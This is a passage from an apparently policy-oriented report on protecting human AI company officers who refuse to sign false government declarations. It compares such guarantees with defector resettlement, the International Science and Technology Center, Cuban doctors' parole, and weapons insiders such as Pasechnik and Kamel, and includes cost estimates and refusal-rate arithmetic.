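Families also have to consider whether the state they fled will come after them. Sergei Skripal, a Russian military intelligence officer imprisoned in Russia for spying for Britain, moved to England after a prisoner exchange in 2010 and lived in Salisbury under his own name. On March 4, 2018, Russian agents tried to kill him with the nerve agent Novichok. He and his daughter survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after coming into contact with the discarded poison. Lord Hughes, who led the public inquiry, concluded that President Vladimir Putin had authorised the attack, according to Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry* (2025).

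Hughes criticised British officials for making too few regular written assessments of the risk to Skripal. But he thought it had been reasonable to consider an attack unlikely, and he found insufficient grounds to say Skripal should have had a new identity or a secret address, Coast FM reports. Skripal's pardon and exchange had seemed to settle Russia's quarrel with him, and the attack came eight years later.

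Maxim Kuzminov, a Russian pilot, flew his military helicopter to Ukraine in August 2023, and Ukraine announced a reward of $500,000. He moved to Spain under another name. In February 2024 gunmen shot him dead in the garage of an apartment building near Alicante. Investigators suspected Russian involvement. Spanish media reported that he had been in touch with a former girlfriend in Russia, which may be how the killers found him. He had received money and new papers, but he was living outside Ukraine, which had promised to protect him.

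The CIA has done better, at least by its own officers' account. Augustyn told The Washington Times (2021) that it had kept the defectors in its care safe, despite some close calls. Russian agents in Florida nearly found Aleksandr Poteyev, a former intelligence colonel, after he bought a fishing licence in his real name. Oleg Smolenkov, a Kremlin aide whom the CIA brought out in 2017, kept his name, which appeared on the deed of a house he bought with nearly $1 million from the agency. He had to move again in 2019, when journalists and the Russian government revealed his identity. Alexander Zaporozhsky ignored the CIA's warnings and flew to Moscow in 2001 for a reunion of former KGB officers. Police arrested him on arrival, and he spent most of the next decade in prison.

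Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*, a report for the American organisation Freedom House, counted 126 physical incidents in which governments targeted exiles in 2025, and 1,375 since 2014. The 2025 total was lower than the 160 that Freedom House's *Mass Incidents Mark Dramatic Year of Transnational Repression* reported for 2024, but the number of governments responsible rose from 23 to 30. China, Vietnam and Russia were responsible for the most incidents in 2025, according to Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025*. The counts can't show how likely any one exile is to be attacked, because nobody knows how many people these governments would like to reach.

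Detentions and unlawful deportations, usually with the host country's help, made up 97 of the 126 incidents, although murders are the best-known cases. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan describe how Thailand sent forty Uyghur men back to China in February 2025, even though other countries had offered to take them. A Thai minister said that returning them had avoided Chinese retaliation. Over half the incidents took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa, compared with fourteen in Europe and ten in the Americas. At least eleven incidents involved notices that governments had circulated through Interpol, the international police organisation. An officer would therefore be safest in a country that the compelling state cannot easily pressure, and should take legal advice before travelling anywhere else. The main danger for an American officer would be extradition, so the guarantee should rule it out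 for the refusal and for any charge arising from it.

A new identity would protect AI officers less well than it protected spies. Their faces and voices are on conference videos, and software can match their faces to a photograph in seconds. Changing names would also cut them off from the publications and references they need for professional work. Augustyn said every valuable Chinese defector his office handled had changed names, so officers from China might still choose to. Others might prefer to live openly with guards and a monitored house. Each family should make that choice and be able to change it later.

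### Questions to ask about an offer

Officers should put these questions to the receiving state before they accept a post as signer, while they still have time to consult a lawyer:

- Can the body making the promise grant residence and money itself, or does it need another agency's approval?
- What must the officer do to qualify, and can anyone later demand more information as a condition of payment?
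- When does the family receive permanent residence, and do the spouse and children keep it, with their share of the money, if the couple divorces or the officer dies?
- Who holds the money now, in which country and currency, and do payments restart if the officer finds a job and then loses it?
- Who settles a dispute, how long may it take, and does support continue in the meantime?
- If the family changes names, will they have school records, qualifications and a work history under the new ones?
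- Who assesses the threat to the family, how often do they put it in writing, and who pays for another move if the address leaks?
- Will the receiving state refuse extradition, and which other countries are safe to visit?
- Who will speak the family's language and spend time with them without also being responsible for questioning them?
- Can the officer talk privately to someone who accepted a similar offer at least five years ago?

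## Guaranteed work, and the lesson of paying weapons scientists

An officer's family may still be unhappy with an income and a safe address if the officer has nothing to do. Defectors complained that nobody used their skills, and an executive who leaves at 45 could have twenty working years ahead. A guarantee could therefore include a job.

Governments have some experience of finding work for people whose knowledge worries them. The main example is the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which paid Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research in their own countries. An exit guarantee would instead help people leave, so only some of the Center's methods would probably be useful.

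### How the Center worked

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many research institutes received only a quarter to a half of their 1980 budgets, according to *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. A mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month, and institutes often paid salaries months late. Western governments feared that weapons designers would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. In 1991, Germany proposed an international programme to support the designers. The United States, Japan, Russia and the European Community signed the agreement to create it in Moscow on November 27, 1992.

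Under Article II of the *Agreement Establishing an International Science and Technology Center*, reprinted by the National Academies, the Center's main aim was to give weapons scientists and engineers "opportunities to redirect their talents to peaceful activities", mainly at institutes in Russia and other former Soviet states. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, say more bluntly that the Center existed to keep these scientists at home and away from countries that wanted such weapons. The agreement also listed wider goals, such as helping the move to a market economy, but it did not promise anyone a permanent job.

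Russian legislators were suspicious even of a programme that paid Russians to stay in Russia. They argued that diplomatic status would let the Center's foreign staff spy without fear of punishment, and that its audits would open sensitive sites to foreigners. President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in October 1993 before it had ratified the agreement. The four parties opened the Center the following March under a temporary protocol.

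A team at an institute applied for a grant with a proposal that named its members and described their experience. The Russian government had to approve each project in writing and agree to let auditors in, so nobody could receive a grant against the state's wishes. Under the National Academies' *Statute of the International Science and Technology Center*, scientific review took up to 45 days, and the governing board then normally had at least 45 more to consider the proposal. The board decided by consensus, although its former Soviet members took no part in funding decisions. Each donor chose which projects to pay for, and the United States covered the full cost only if most of the team were weapons scientists.

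The Center paid salaries directly into the scientists' bank accounts, tax-free. An institute could take at most 10% of the direct costs, excluding equipment and travel, for overhead. These rules kept most of the money away from managers who might not have passed it on, but a director could still cut a grant holder's ordinary salary to even out pay among the staff.

Alessi and Lehman report that by mid-1998 the Center had funded 593 projects worth nearly $175 million, involving 21,000 people at nearly 300 institutes. That is about $8,300 a person, or roughly $280 a month over an average project of 30 months. This amount includes equipment and other costs, and the work typically took about half of a scientist's time.

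### Whether the grants kept scientists from leaving

The National Research Council sent a committee to 13 institutes, where it met about 100 scientists. By March 1996 the Center had paid part of the salaries of about 12,500 people, and the committee concluded that the Center had met its main objective. The Center had done less well at connecting research to the market. Only 7% of the scientists it funded had a background in chemical or biological weapons, which the committee thought too few given the danger.

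However, the Center's stated aim was to offer opportunities, which it could do largely by funding decent civilian projects. The committee mostly heard from people who depended on those grants and did not compare them with scientists who had none. It also noted that the Russian government seemed to allow very little emigration from Arzamas-16, one of the country's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, so some grant holders may have stayed because they could not leave.

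Alessi and Lehman went further, writing that the Center had helped prevent a massive "brain drain". Alessi had been the first American member of the Center's board, and Lehman was its chairman. Lehman was still chairing board meetings in December 2025, according to ISTC. They were arguing for more American funding, and their article includes no estimate of how many scientists would have left without the grants.

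Few weapons experts seem to have left Russia, at least in some fields. In *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon*, a master's thesis based on published sources, Shalkovskyi (2002) concludes that Russia lost very few chemical and biological weapons experts, although Iran and Syria hired some. Scientists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe Russian institutions' training of foreign specialists as a growing problem, and mention a St. Petersburg course for Iranian students that the Russian government closed in 1998.

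Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) provides the best evidence because it compares scientists who had Western grants with those who did not. The survey covered 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes, and about a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The share was 12% among grant recipients and 25% among the rest, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a 2004 lecture by Ball. Half of the sample had received grants, so these figures imply an overall share of about 18.5%, slightly below the 21% that Ball gave in the same lecture.

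According to the abstract of a conference paper also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, grants from Russian sources did not reduce scientists' willingness to go. Contact with foreign colleagues may therefore have mattered as well as money, although Western grants may have been larger.

The survey may exaggerate the effect of the grants. They were not awarded at random, and scientists who could win one probably already had better prospects at home. Telling a researcher that you would consider a job is also very different from taking it. The atomic energy ministry kept the survey team out of its institutes, so the results do not cover the main nuclear weapons laboratories. The State Department programme that ran America's part in the Center also paid for the survey. Even if the grants caused the whole difference between grant holders and other scientists, about one grant holder in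 eight would still have considered going.

A related American programme often paid the wrong people. The Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention matched former Soviet weapons scientists with American laboratories and companies, and the department said it had engaged more than 16,770 scientists. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 97 projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists involved claimed no weapons experience. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reports that the agency in charge agreed that background checks needed to improve but disputed GAO's recommendation to reassess whether the programme was still necessary.

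A guarantee for AI signers would avoid that problem, because the agreement would name them, but it could still repeat another mistake. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* describes how the Center and the Energy Department programme drifted from creating permanent civilian jobs to counting the scientists "engaged" in short projects. Engagement was easier to achieve and looked better to a sceptical Congress. The programmes could report tens of thousands of participants but never created more than a few thousand jobs. An office that finds work for AI officers should therefore publish how many still have suitable jobs after five years.

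### The charge that the grants sustained weapons institutes

Most grant holders kept their posts at institutes that still did weapons work, and the Center paid for only about half of their time. Some members of Congress argued early on that American money was helping the Russian military. Critics later got better evidence from the audit of the Energy Department's programme, in which officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told GAO that the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists who might otherwise have moved to the West. In The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011), Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon non-proliferation official, said that by supporting weapons institutes, the Center had probably undone whatever good it did.

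The Center's officials replied that they had never set out to end all weapons research in Russia. They wanted to make scientists less likely to sell their knowledge abroad, and part-time civilian work could do that. The National Research Council found no evidence that the Center's money had supported military work. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, argued in 2011 that Russia's institutes posed little threat to the United States compared with the weapons programmes of countries like Iran.

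These replies address the misuse of grants better than they address the subsidy. If a foreign donor pays half of a scientist's salary, a poor institute can keep a scientist it would otherwise have lost, even if every dollar goes to civilian research. A foreign grant to an AI officer who stayed at a cheating company could help the company in the same way, but a job abroad would not help the officer's old employer.

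### Russia's withdrawal and the Center today

On August 11, 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the agreement, which let any party leave with six months' notice. Sergei Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington, who had negotiated the Center's creation, told reporters that it had accomplished its mission. The economy had recovered, and the government increasingly found foreign aid embarrassing. Ryan thought that Russia's security service also worried about scientists letting state secrets slip. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* presents the decision as a sign that Russian scientists had lost political influence.

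By then the Center had channelled more than $800 million into over 2,600 projects, according to ISTC (2009). In April 2011 its director was still negotiating an orderly end to 355 Russian projects worth about $155 million. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, nearly five years after the decree, as ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement* records.

The Center moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, and in December 2015 its members signed a new agreement without Russia. ISTC now counts more than 85,000 scientists and $1.5 billion over its whole history, but its work has changed. In 2026 it helped run training on small nuclear reactors, a biosecurity workshop and a conference on diseases that spread between animals and people. ISTC reports that its board met in Armenia that October. Projects that Japan agreed to fund in December 2025 cover hydrogen production and how wild cereals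 adapt to radioactive contamination.

A smaller sister organisation, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, lost one of its two main donors much more suddenly. In September 2025, American representatives took part in the board meeting that approved $16.2 million in funding for the year. On January 7, 2026, the Trump administration ordered the United States to leave the center and 65 other international organisations, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center*. The European Union still funds the center.

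### How far the comparison holds for AI officers

Russia consented to the Center's grants, and the scientists did not disobey anyone by taking them. A government is unlikely to consent to such help for an officer who has just defied it, and it can still pay, promote and arrest people. An extra few hundred dollars a month made a large difference to someone who earned $100, but it would make little to an AI executive.

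The survey may even weaken the case for an exit guarantee. It suggests that people with interesting, properly paid work at home are less inclined to go abroad, and a senior AI officer has such work until the order arrives.

Paying people to work in their own country might still help officers whose government would dismiss but not imprison them. In the earlier model, dismissal scored −30 and signing −5, so an officer would refuse and stay only if not lying was worth more than 25 points. A guaranteed civilian job at home that halved the loss from dismissal would lower that threshold to 10. An agreement could require each member state to let an international fund employ dismissed officers on its territory. A government that was already cheating might block the fund, but the other members would notice.

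For officers who do go abroad, direct payment is the easiest of the Center's methods to copy. The independent trustee proposed earlier could pay the officer's salary directly rather than through the employer. A university or institute that came to dislike the officer's opinions could then end the placement but not the salary.

The Center's experience also suggests that the work has to be real and involve colleagues. Russian grant holders told the National Research Council that Americans who had enthusiastically backed their proposals then took little part, in many cases perhaps making one short visit a year. Permission to enter a country, like that granted by the 1992 immigration law, does not by itself provide such work. Eisner's *U.S. Could Benefit Greatly From Aiding Ex-Soviet Scientists* describes former military researchers who were already in the United States and still looking for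 research work.

Multinational funding has a mixed record. Alessi and Lehman thought it protected the Center from the charge of being an American scheme to exploit a weakened Russia, and the Center survived the loss of its host. But the other donors to the Ukrainian center now have to replace the American contribution or do without it. Countries backing a job guarantee should pay in advance for each officer they accept, and a country that later withdraws should not get that money back.

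### Who would employ the officer, and on what terms

A rival AI developer would be the worst employer, even though it could offer the most familiar work and the highest salary. It would benefit from whatever the officer knew, and the accused government could plausibly claim that the officer refused in order to get the job. The verifier would also be a poor employer at first, because its inspectors would be checking a colleague's accusation.

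Universities and public research institutes would be safer. The countries behind the guarantee could set up a small placement office that employs the officer and lends them to a willing host. If no host came forward, the officer would work for the office itself.

Suitable work would depend on the officer's old post. A head of research could study how to test models for dangerous abilities, while a head of infrastructure could run computing for a hospital system or a weather service. A chief executive would be harder to place, since public institutes need few of them, and might prefer a grant to start a civilian company.

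The Center's procedure could take about three months from proposal to approval, but an officer may have only a few days to decide whether to sign. The office should therefore agree on written terms with each officer when the officer becomes a signer, and start paying the salary on the day of the refusal, even if a placement takes a year to find.

The salary should probably match that of a senior public-sector researcher, because a very generous offer would have the drawbacks described earlier. Like the family payments, the salary should not depend on how much the officer reveals.

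Officers will know both company and state secrets. The Center's statute committed it to guard against using its projects to seek national security information, and its staff had to protect business secrets while they worked there and for two years afterwards. An officer's contract could similarly bar the officer from sharing the old company's code, model weights or training methods, and bar the host from asking for them. The only exception would be for evidence of a violation, which the officer could give to the verifier.

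An officer could transfer a great deal of knowledge by training a laboratory's engineers, so a ban on handing over documents would not be enough. The contract should also keep the officer out of frontier model development for perhaps two years and continue full pay during that time, a protection that the former spy in *Tenet v. Doe* lacked.

A job guarantee could still look like poaching. Some Russian critics said that the Center let foreigners steal the country's best ideas and brightest scientists, although its purpose was to keep them in Russia. A programme that employs people after they leave their country will face stronger complaints. It could give critics less reason to complain by publishing its salaries, accepting only people who were named as signers and refused to sign, and never approaching other staff. An officer who later joined an AI developer would lose the guaranteed salary,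 but the family would keep its right to live in the host country.

### What a job guarantee might cost

The figures in this example are invented:

- The guarantee covers 100 signers, of whom five leave each year.
- Each officer who leaves receives ten years of support.
- An officer costs $400,000 a year, made up of $250,000 in salary and benefits and $150,000 for an office, assistants and computing.
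- The placement office costs $2 million a year to run.

The scheme would cost $4 million in its first year, when it supports five officers, and $22 million in its tenth, when it supports fifty. The total over ten years would be $130 million. These figures ignore inflation and exclude housing, security and the family payments described earlier. The first American contribution to the Center was $25 million in early-1990s dollars.

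The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the yearly cost once the number of officers has levelled off.

| Assumption (starting value) | Lower value | Yearly cost | Higher value | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers leaving each year (5) | 1 | $6 million | 10 | $42 million |
| Years of support (10) | 5 | $12 million | 20 | $42 million |
| Cost of each officer per year ($400,000) | $200,000 | $12 million | $3 million | $152 million |
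| Placement office ($2 million) | $1 million | $21 million | $5 million | $25 million |

Doubling the number of departures, the length of support or the cost per officer would add $20 million a year. The total depends most on the cost per officer, because pay has by far the widest plausible range. Some signers will have earned millions of dollars a year and might ask for the same abroad. Governments can control this cost by refusing to match those incomes.

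They have much less control over departures. Five a year is probably too many for an agreement that is working. In the earlier example, a hundred signers produced about two refusals a year, and two departures a year would cost $10 million. Covering more signers would add almost nothing to the cost unless more of them left.

Officers would probably leave in groups, though, because a government that starts cheating may threaten all of its signers at once. If thirty officers left in one year, the fund would owe them $12 million a year for a decade, or $120 million in all. The contributing countries should therefore keep a reserve, even if several years pass without a refusal.

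If officers gave up the $150,000 yearly family payment while they drew a salary, the fund would save up to $7.5 million of the $22 million. The payment would have to restart automatically when the job ended.

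## Whether guarantees have led more people to refuse or leave

No government has offered AI company officers an exit guarantee, so we can only guess how many would leave because of one. Governments have made standing offers to people in state service, and some counted those who accepted. These counts can overstate an offer's effect because they don't show how many people would have left anyway. If a hundred people accept an offer and eighty would have left without it, the offer caused only twenty to leave.

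### Cuban doctors on missions abroad

Cuba sends tens of thousands of doctors, nurses and other health workers abroad and keeps most of what the host countries pay for them. In August 2006 the American government announced that it would use parole, a power to let someone in without a visa, to admit medical staff whom Cuba had sent to work or study in a third country, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Cuban Medical Professional Parole Program* (2009). WUSF's *Last Cuban Doctor Defectors Arrive In U.S* (2017) reports that those who qualified could apply for permission to work immediately and for residence after a year.

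Officials had approved just over 7,000 applications by the autumn of 2015. As a rough estimate, if Cuba had 40,000 medical staff abroad at any time and a posting lasted two or three years, between 120,000 and 180,000 people would have had the chance to apply over those nine years, and about 4% to 6% of them would have succeeded.

Applicants to the medical programme had all left Cuba already, and the United States already welcomed many Cubans. Bier (2025), in testimony to Congress, describes the "wet foot, dry foot" policy, which from 1995 let in Cubans who reached American soil but not those intercepted at sea. A doctor in Venezuela could in principle travel overland to the US-Mexico border and ask to enter. The medical programme let the doctor apply at an American embassy and fly to Miami instead. In the earlier model, this mainly raised the chance of arriving (p) and barely changed the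 value of life in the United States (R).

The programme is good evidence that people in state service will use a safe route if they have one. It is much weaker evidence of how many left because of it, since some would have gone overland or settled in the host country anyway. Events in Brazil suggest that the number who would have settled could be large. In November 2018, almost two years after the American programme ended, Cuba recalled more than 8,000 doctors from Brazil in a dispute with the president-elect, Jair Bolsonaro, and around 2,000 stayed. They had some help, since Bolsonaro had said he would give them asylum and some had married Brazilians. But the recall may have mattered as much as the help, because it made every doctor choose by a fixed date, as an order to sign a false statement would.

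The Obama administration closed the medical programme on January 12, 2017, while it was trying to improve relations with Cuba. "Wet foot, dry foot" expired the same day, according to the US immigration service's web page *Humanitarian*. People who had already applied could still come. Yoandri Pavot, whom Cuba had posted to a violent part of Venezuela, had applied just in time. He reached Miami that February, one of twenty medical staff to arrive that day, and told reporters he wished the United States would give those left behind a chance. Some of them had deserted their missions but had not yet applied. They had lost their jobs, and Cuba generally barred deserters from returning for eight years.

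A guarantee for signers could end just as suddenly if the receiving state wanted better relations with the compelling state. Its terms for ending should therefore cover everyone who accepted a post as signer while it was in force, as well as those who have already refused.

### A reward for stolen fighters

In April 1953, near the end of the Korean War, the American-led United Nations Command offered asylum and $50,000 to any communist pilot who delivered a working jet fighter, and another $50,000 to the first who did. It particularly wanted a MiG-15, the best Soviet-built fighter in the war. *Operation Moolah*, Friedman's history of the campaign, reports that two bombers dropped more than a million leaflets along the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, and aircraft dropped another half-million over two airfields in May. Fourteen radio stations broadcast the offer in Korean, Russian, Mandarin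 and Cantonese.

No pilot had accepted the reward offer by the armistice on July 27, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *The Story of the MiG-15bis on Display*. On September 21, Lieutenant No Kum-sok of the North Korean air force landed a MiG-15 at Kimpo air base, near Seoul. He had never heard of the reward. Kadena Air Base's *The MiG-15 and the Kadena connection* adds that the US Air Force had set no money aside to pay it.

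Fighter pilots could leave in the planes they flew, and Lieutenant No's flight took thirteen minutes, but he put his chance of landing safely at one in five. The offer did not improve those odds, and its instructions might have made them worse. The leaflet told pilots to fly by way of an island in the Yellow Sea, and No told Friedman that American fighters would have shot them down on that route. He also said that nobody had taught the American pilots how to escort a defector.

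He was unlikely to hear of the offer anyway. His squadron was in China, about fifty miles from the river, and he remembered the barracks radio staying on the official station. Reading an enemy leaflet was punishable by death. He also did not know what a dollar could buy, and thought a promise of "freedom and a job in America" would have worked better than cash. That is one man's opinion, and he had been planning to escape since he entered the naval academy at seventeen. His mother had already reached South Korea, so the North could not hold her.

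The American government then gave other pilots good reason to doubt it. Within days of the landing, it withdrew the cash offer for further aircraft. President Dwight Eisenhower disliked paying defectors, and his administration secretly tried to avoid handing over the money, according to an article by Blaine Harden that Friedman quotes. Lieutenant No waited more than eight months for his $100,000, which came in a trust that he did not understand and at first refused to sign for. The trust paid him $5,000 at once and $250 a month, and he had no access to the rest.

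The campaign may have hurt the communist air forces even though nobody accepted its offer. The American leaflet unit claimed that these forces grounded their MiGs for eight days after the campaign began and flew 21% fewer sorties in May and June than in the sixty days before. According to a British paper from 1958, American pilots shot down 13.6% of the MiGs they met during the campaign, up from 4.4% in the previous ninety days. One explanation is that commanders had replaced skilled pilots with politically reliable ones. But bad weather could have caused the pause, and American fighters were attacking MiGs as they took off and landed. Nobody can separate these causes without comparing a similar air force that fought under the same conditions but received no offer.

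### South Korea's offer to North Koreans

South Korea treats North Koreans as its own citizens, so defectors who arrive do not have to qualify as refugees. The Ministry of Unification's *Settlement Support for North Korean Defectors* lists a basic payment of 8 million won for a single person (roughly $6,000), 16 million won towards housing, and up to 25.1 million won for people who complete training or find work. The government later proposed more settlement funding in its 2025 budget, according to The Korea Times (2024).

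Far fewer people now reach the South to take up this offer, while the lives of those who do have improved. The table uses figures from the Ministry of Unification.

| Year | Arrivals | Defectors in work | Defectors on basic welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,914 | 41.9% | 54.9% |
| 2019 | 1,047 | 58.2% | 23.8% |
| 2021 | 63 | 56.7% | 22.8% |
| 2025 | 223 | 61.3% | 23.4% |

Arrivals of North Korean defectors in South Korea in 2025 were 92% below the peak. In the first half of 2026, 63 people arrived, over a third fewer than a year earlier, according to Noovo Info's *En Corée du Nord, un effondrement des défections vers le Sud* (2026). The article describes North Korea's fences and cameras along the Chinese border, and strips of sand that preserve footprints. China has reportedly added hundreds of facial-recognition cameras on its side.

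In the model's terms, R rose, p fell sharply, and arrivals fell with p. This supports the earlier conclusion that a more generous offer does little to make up for a dangerous exit. However, the evidence consists only of yearly totals, and other influences on the wish to leave may have changed when North Korea closed its border during the pandemic. South Korea also makes its offer to all North Koreans, so there is no comparison group. But the offer did not get worse in 2020, when arrivals fell by 78% from the year before.

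The ministry has recorded the occupations of 34,536 of these defectors. Workers and unemployed people make up 84%, and 6.5% had been in management (565), the military (900) or the professions (792).

South Korea pays North Korean defectors extra for valuable information or equipment. In 2017 the ministry proposed to quadruple the maximum to 1 billion won, then about $860,000, according to DW's *Reward hike for North Korean defectors?* (2017). Typical payments are far smaller, though NK News' *S. Korean payouts for classified N. Korean intel quadrupled since last year* reports the average more than quadrupled after the increase. In 2022, 64 defectors shared 398 million won, or about $4,600 each, and the largest award was 148 million won. The Korea Times' *Rewards for quality information suggest rise in defection by elite N. Koreans* (2023) cites the number of recipients as a sign that more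 of the elite were leaving.

Counts of elite North Korean defectors do not show that more of them are leaving. The Korea Daily's *Rise in ‘elite’ defections suggests ordinary North Koreans more trapped than ever* cites sources who put the number of elite arrivals at 10 in 2019 and about 11 in 2023. Their share of all arrivals rose from about 1% to 5.6% only because far fewer other people could get out. The ten who came in 2019 belonged to three families, so one more family could have looked like a surge.

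The way they left is more informative than their number. Members of the elite often defect from posts abroad, where the state has less control over them. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, the group that arrived in 2023 included diplomats, other officials and students whom North Korea had told to come home. Like the Cuban doctors in Brazil, they received an order when they were already abroad. Signers who travelled abroad with their families to sign would be in a similar position.

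### The CIA and Iran's nuclear scientists

The Los Angeles Times reported in December 2007 that the CIA had started a secret programme two years earlier, which officials called the "Brain Drain", to persuade important people in Iran's nuclear effort to defect. Officials said that fewer than six well-placed Iranians had left and that none of them could give a comprehensive account of the nuclear programme. This count comes from anonymous officials and is nearly twenty years old. It also can't show how often the CIA succeeded without the number of people it approached.

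Iran controlled its scientists' travel, so the CIA tried to give them reasons to go abroad. The journalist Daniel Golden describes in his book *Spy Schools* (2017) how the agency secretly paid for academic conferences in other countries, hoping Iran would send scientists whom CIA officers could approach there. The CIA was therefore offering scientists a chance to leave as well as money and a new home. It could not easily bring their families out too, and Shahram Amiri went back to his family in Iran.

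The number of people who left may also be the wrong measure for this programme. A scientist who accepts the CIA's money and stays in his laboratory is often more useful to the agency than one who has defected to the United States, but he would not appear in any count of defectors. An exit guarantee that covered officers who report in secret would have the same problem, because its most valuable beneficiaries might never leave.

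### Insiders who knew the declarations were false

Most people who accepted these offers had no official lie to expose. Four weapons insiders were closer to a signer's position, because each knew his government was misleading other countries about weapons it had promised to give up or was negotiating to ban.

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons but kept making them. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly fifty institutes and factories worked on them under civilian cover, alongside five military facilities. At the centre of the work was Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director for science, put the programme's total staff at about 70,000. The treaty had no inspectors. From 1987 its members exchanged yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories,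 but the Soviet declarations concealed the weapons work.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a business trip to France. David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the late Cold War arms race, that Pasechnik first tried the Canadian embassy in Paris, which turned him away. He revealed to the British that the Soviet biological weapons programme was much larger than Western intelligence had believed. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites.

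Alibek helped to mislead those visitors. In December 1991 he toured American sites in return and concluded that the United States had no such programme. He quit Biopreparat early in 1992 and moved to the United States with his family later that year. By then Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the programme existed and ordered its end, in April 1992, so Alibek mainly added detail about its size and methods. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within a few years without reaching the Russian military laboratories. The treaty still has no inspectors. The two men told other governments much more about the programme than they had known, but those governments could not use that knowledge to set up lasting verification.

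No standing guarantee seems to have led Pasechnik or Alibek to leave. If Canada had been part of one, the embassy staff would have had Pasechnik's name on a list. Alibek had already quit when Congress passed its visa law for Soviet scientists in October 1992. If they were the only two of Biopreparat's about 9,000 scientists and engineers to reach the West with a full account while the deception lasted, that is one in 4,500, though most of the others knew only part of the work. According to the same article, one reason so few weapons scientists emigrated in the 1990s is that few Russians wanted to leave their family and friends.

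Hussein Kamel's flight to Jordan had a faster effect. The ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to declare its banned weapons to UN inspectors, but Iraq repeatedly filed false declarations that it called full, final and complete. In July 1995 it admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes and much of the concealment, left in August. Within two weeks Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and it led the inspectors to a farm full of documents that it accused Kamel of hiding.

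Iraq did this before the chief inspector, Rolf Ekéus, interviewed Kamel in Amman on August 22. The government was correcting its declarations because of what it expected Kamel to say. An officer who leaves could therefore lead a government to correct a declaration while revealing very little, as long as the government cannot be sure the officer will stay silent.

Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons after the war. That part of the interview stayed confidential until 2003, and the search after the invasion largely confirmed his claim. Verifiers should be as open to a witness's evidence that cheating has stopped as they are to evidence of cheating.

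Kamel left because of a feud with Saddam Hussein's son Uday, and is not known to have relied on any prior guarantee. He took his wife and children with him, and Jordan's king gave them shelter. He had hoped to lead the opposition to Saddam, but the Iraqi exiles wanted nothing to do with him. After six months he accepted the pardon that led to his death. He had reached safety with his family, which most exit plans try to arrange, but he could not bear life there.

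Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist, spoke out while still living in Russia. He had been in charge of protecting a Moscow chemical weapons institute from foreign spies. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in a newspaper that Russia had secretly developed a more powerful nerve agent while negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov the next month. A court began trying him in secret in January 1994 for revealing state secrets, and the authorities dropped the case that March, after scientists and politicians abroad campaigned for him. He moved to the United States in 1995.

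Mirzayanov's warning did very little for verification at the time. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in January 1993, forbids the use of any poison as a weapon, but its routine declarations cover only listed chemicals, and the list left out the nerve agents he had described, now known as Novichok. Members added them in 2019, the year after Russian agents used one against Sergei Skripal. While Mirzayanov was in a Moscow prison, publicity protected him better than any foreign promise could have, and it worked because Russia in 1994 cared what other countries thought.

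### Leaving is different from refusing to sign

None of these four men refused to sign when someone demanded it. Alibek deceived the visiting experts and left more than a year later. Kamel concealed weapons until he fell out with his relatives. Their cases suggest that a government should expect the truth to come out eventually. That is useful to a verifier, but a guarantee for signers is supposed to change what happens by the deadline.

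The asylum seekers who refused to falsify or sign a document, such as Liri Marku and Mimi Meçe, had no guarantee when they refused and looked for a country to take them in afterwards. Their cases show that people can refuse without a guarantee, but courts never see those who gave in, so nobody can tell how rare such refusals are.

Historians have a rough count of everyone who faced one famous demand, the oath of loyalty to the regime that Italy's Fascist government required of university professors in 1931. About a dozen out of some 1,200 refused, and they lost their posts. Of those who refused, the art historian Lionello Venturi moved to Paris, while the ancient historian Gaetano De Sanctis stayed in Rome. Many who took the oath said they could do more good by keeping their students. An oath of loyalty is easier to justify than a false statement of fact, but AI officers could similarly tell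 themselves that they would do more good by keeping their engineers.

If signers refused at the same rate of about 1%, and independently of one another, the chance that at least one of five would refuse to sign a false declaration would be about 5%. A guarantee that tripled the refusal rate would raise that chance to 14%. This would help the verifier, but 86% of false declarations would still have all five signatures. The guarantee would have to raise the refusal rate much further for five signatures to be strong evidence of honesty.

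### What a good test would look like

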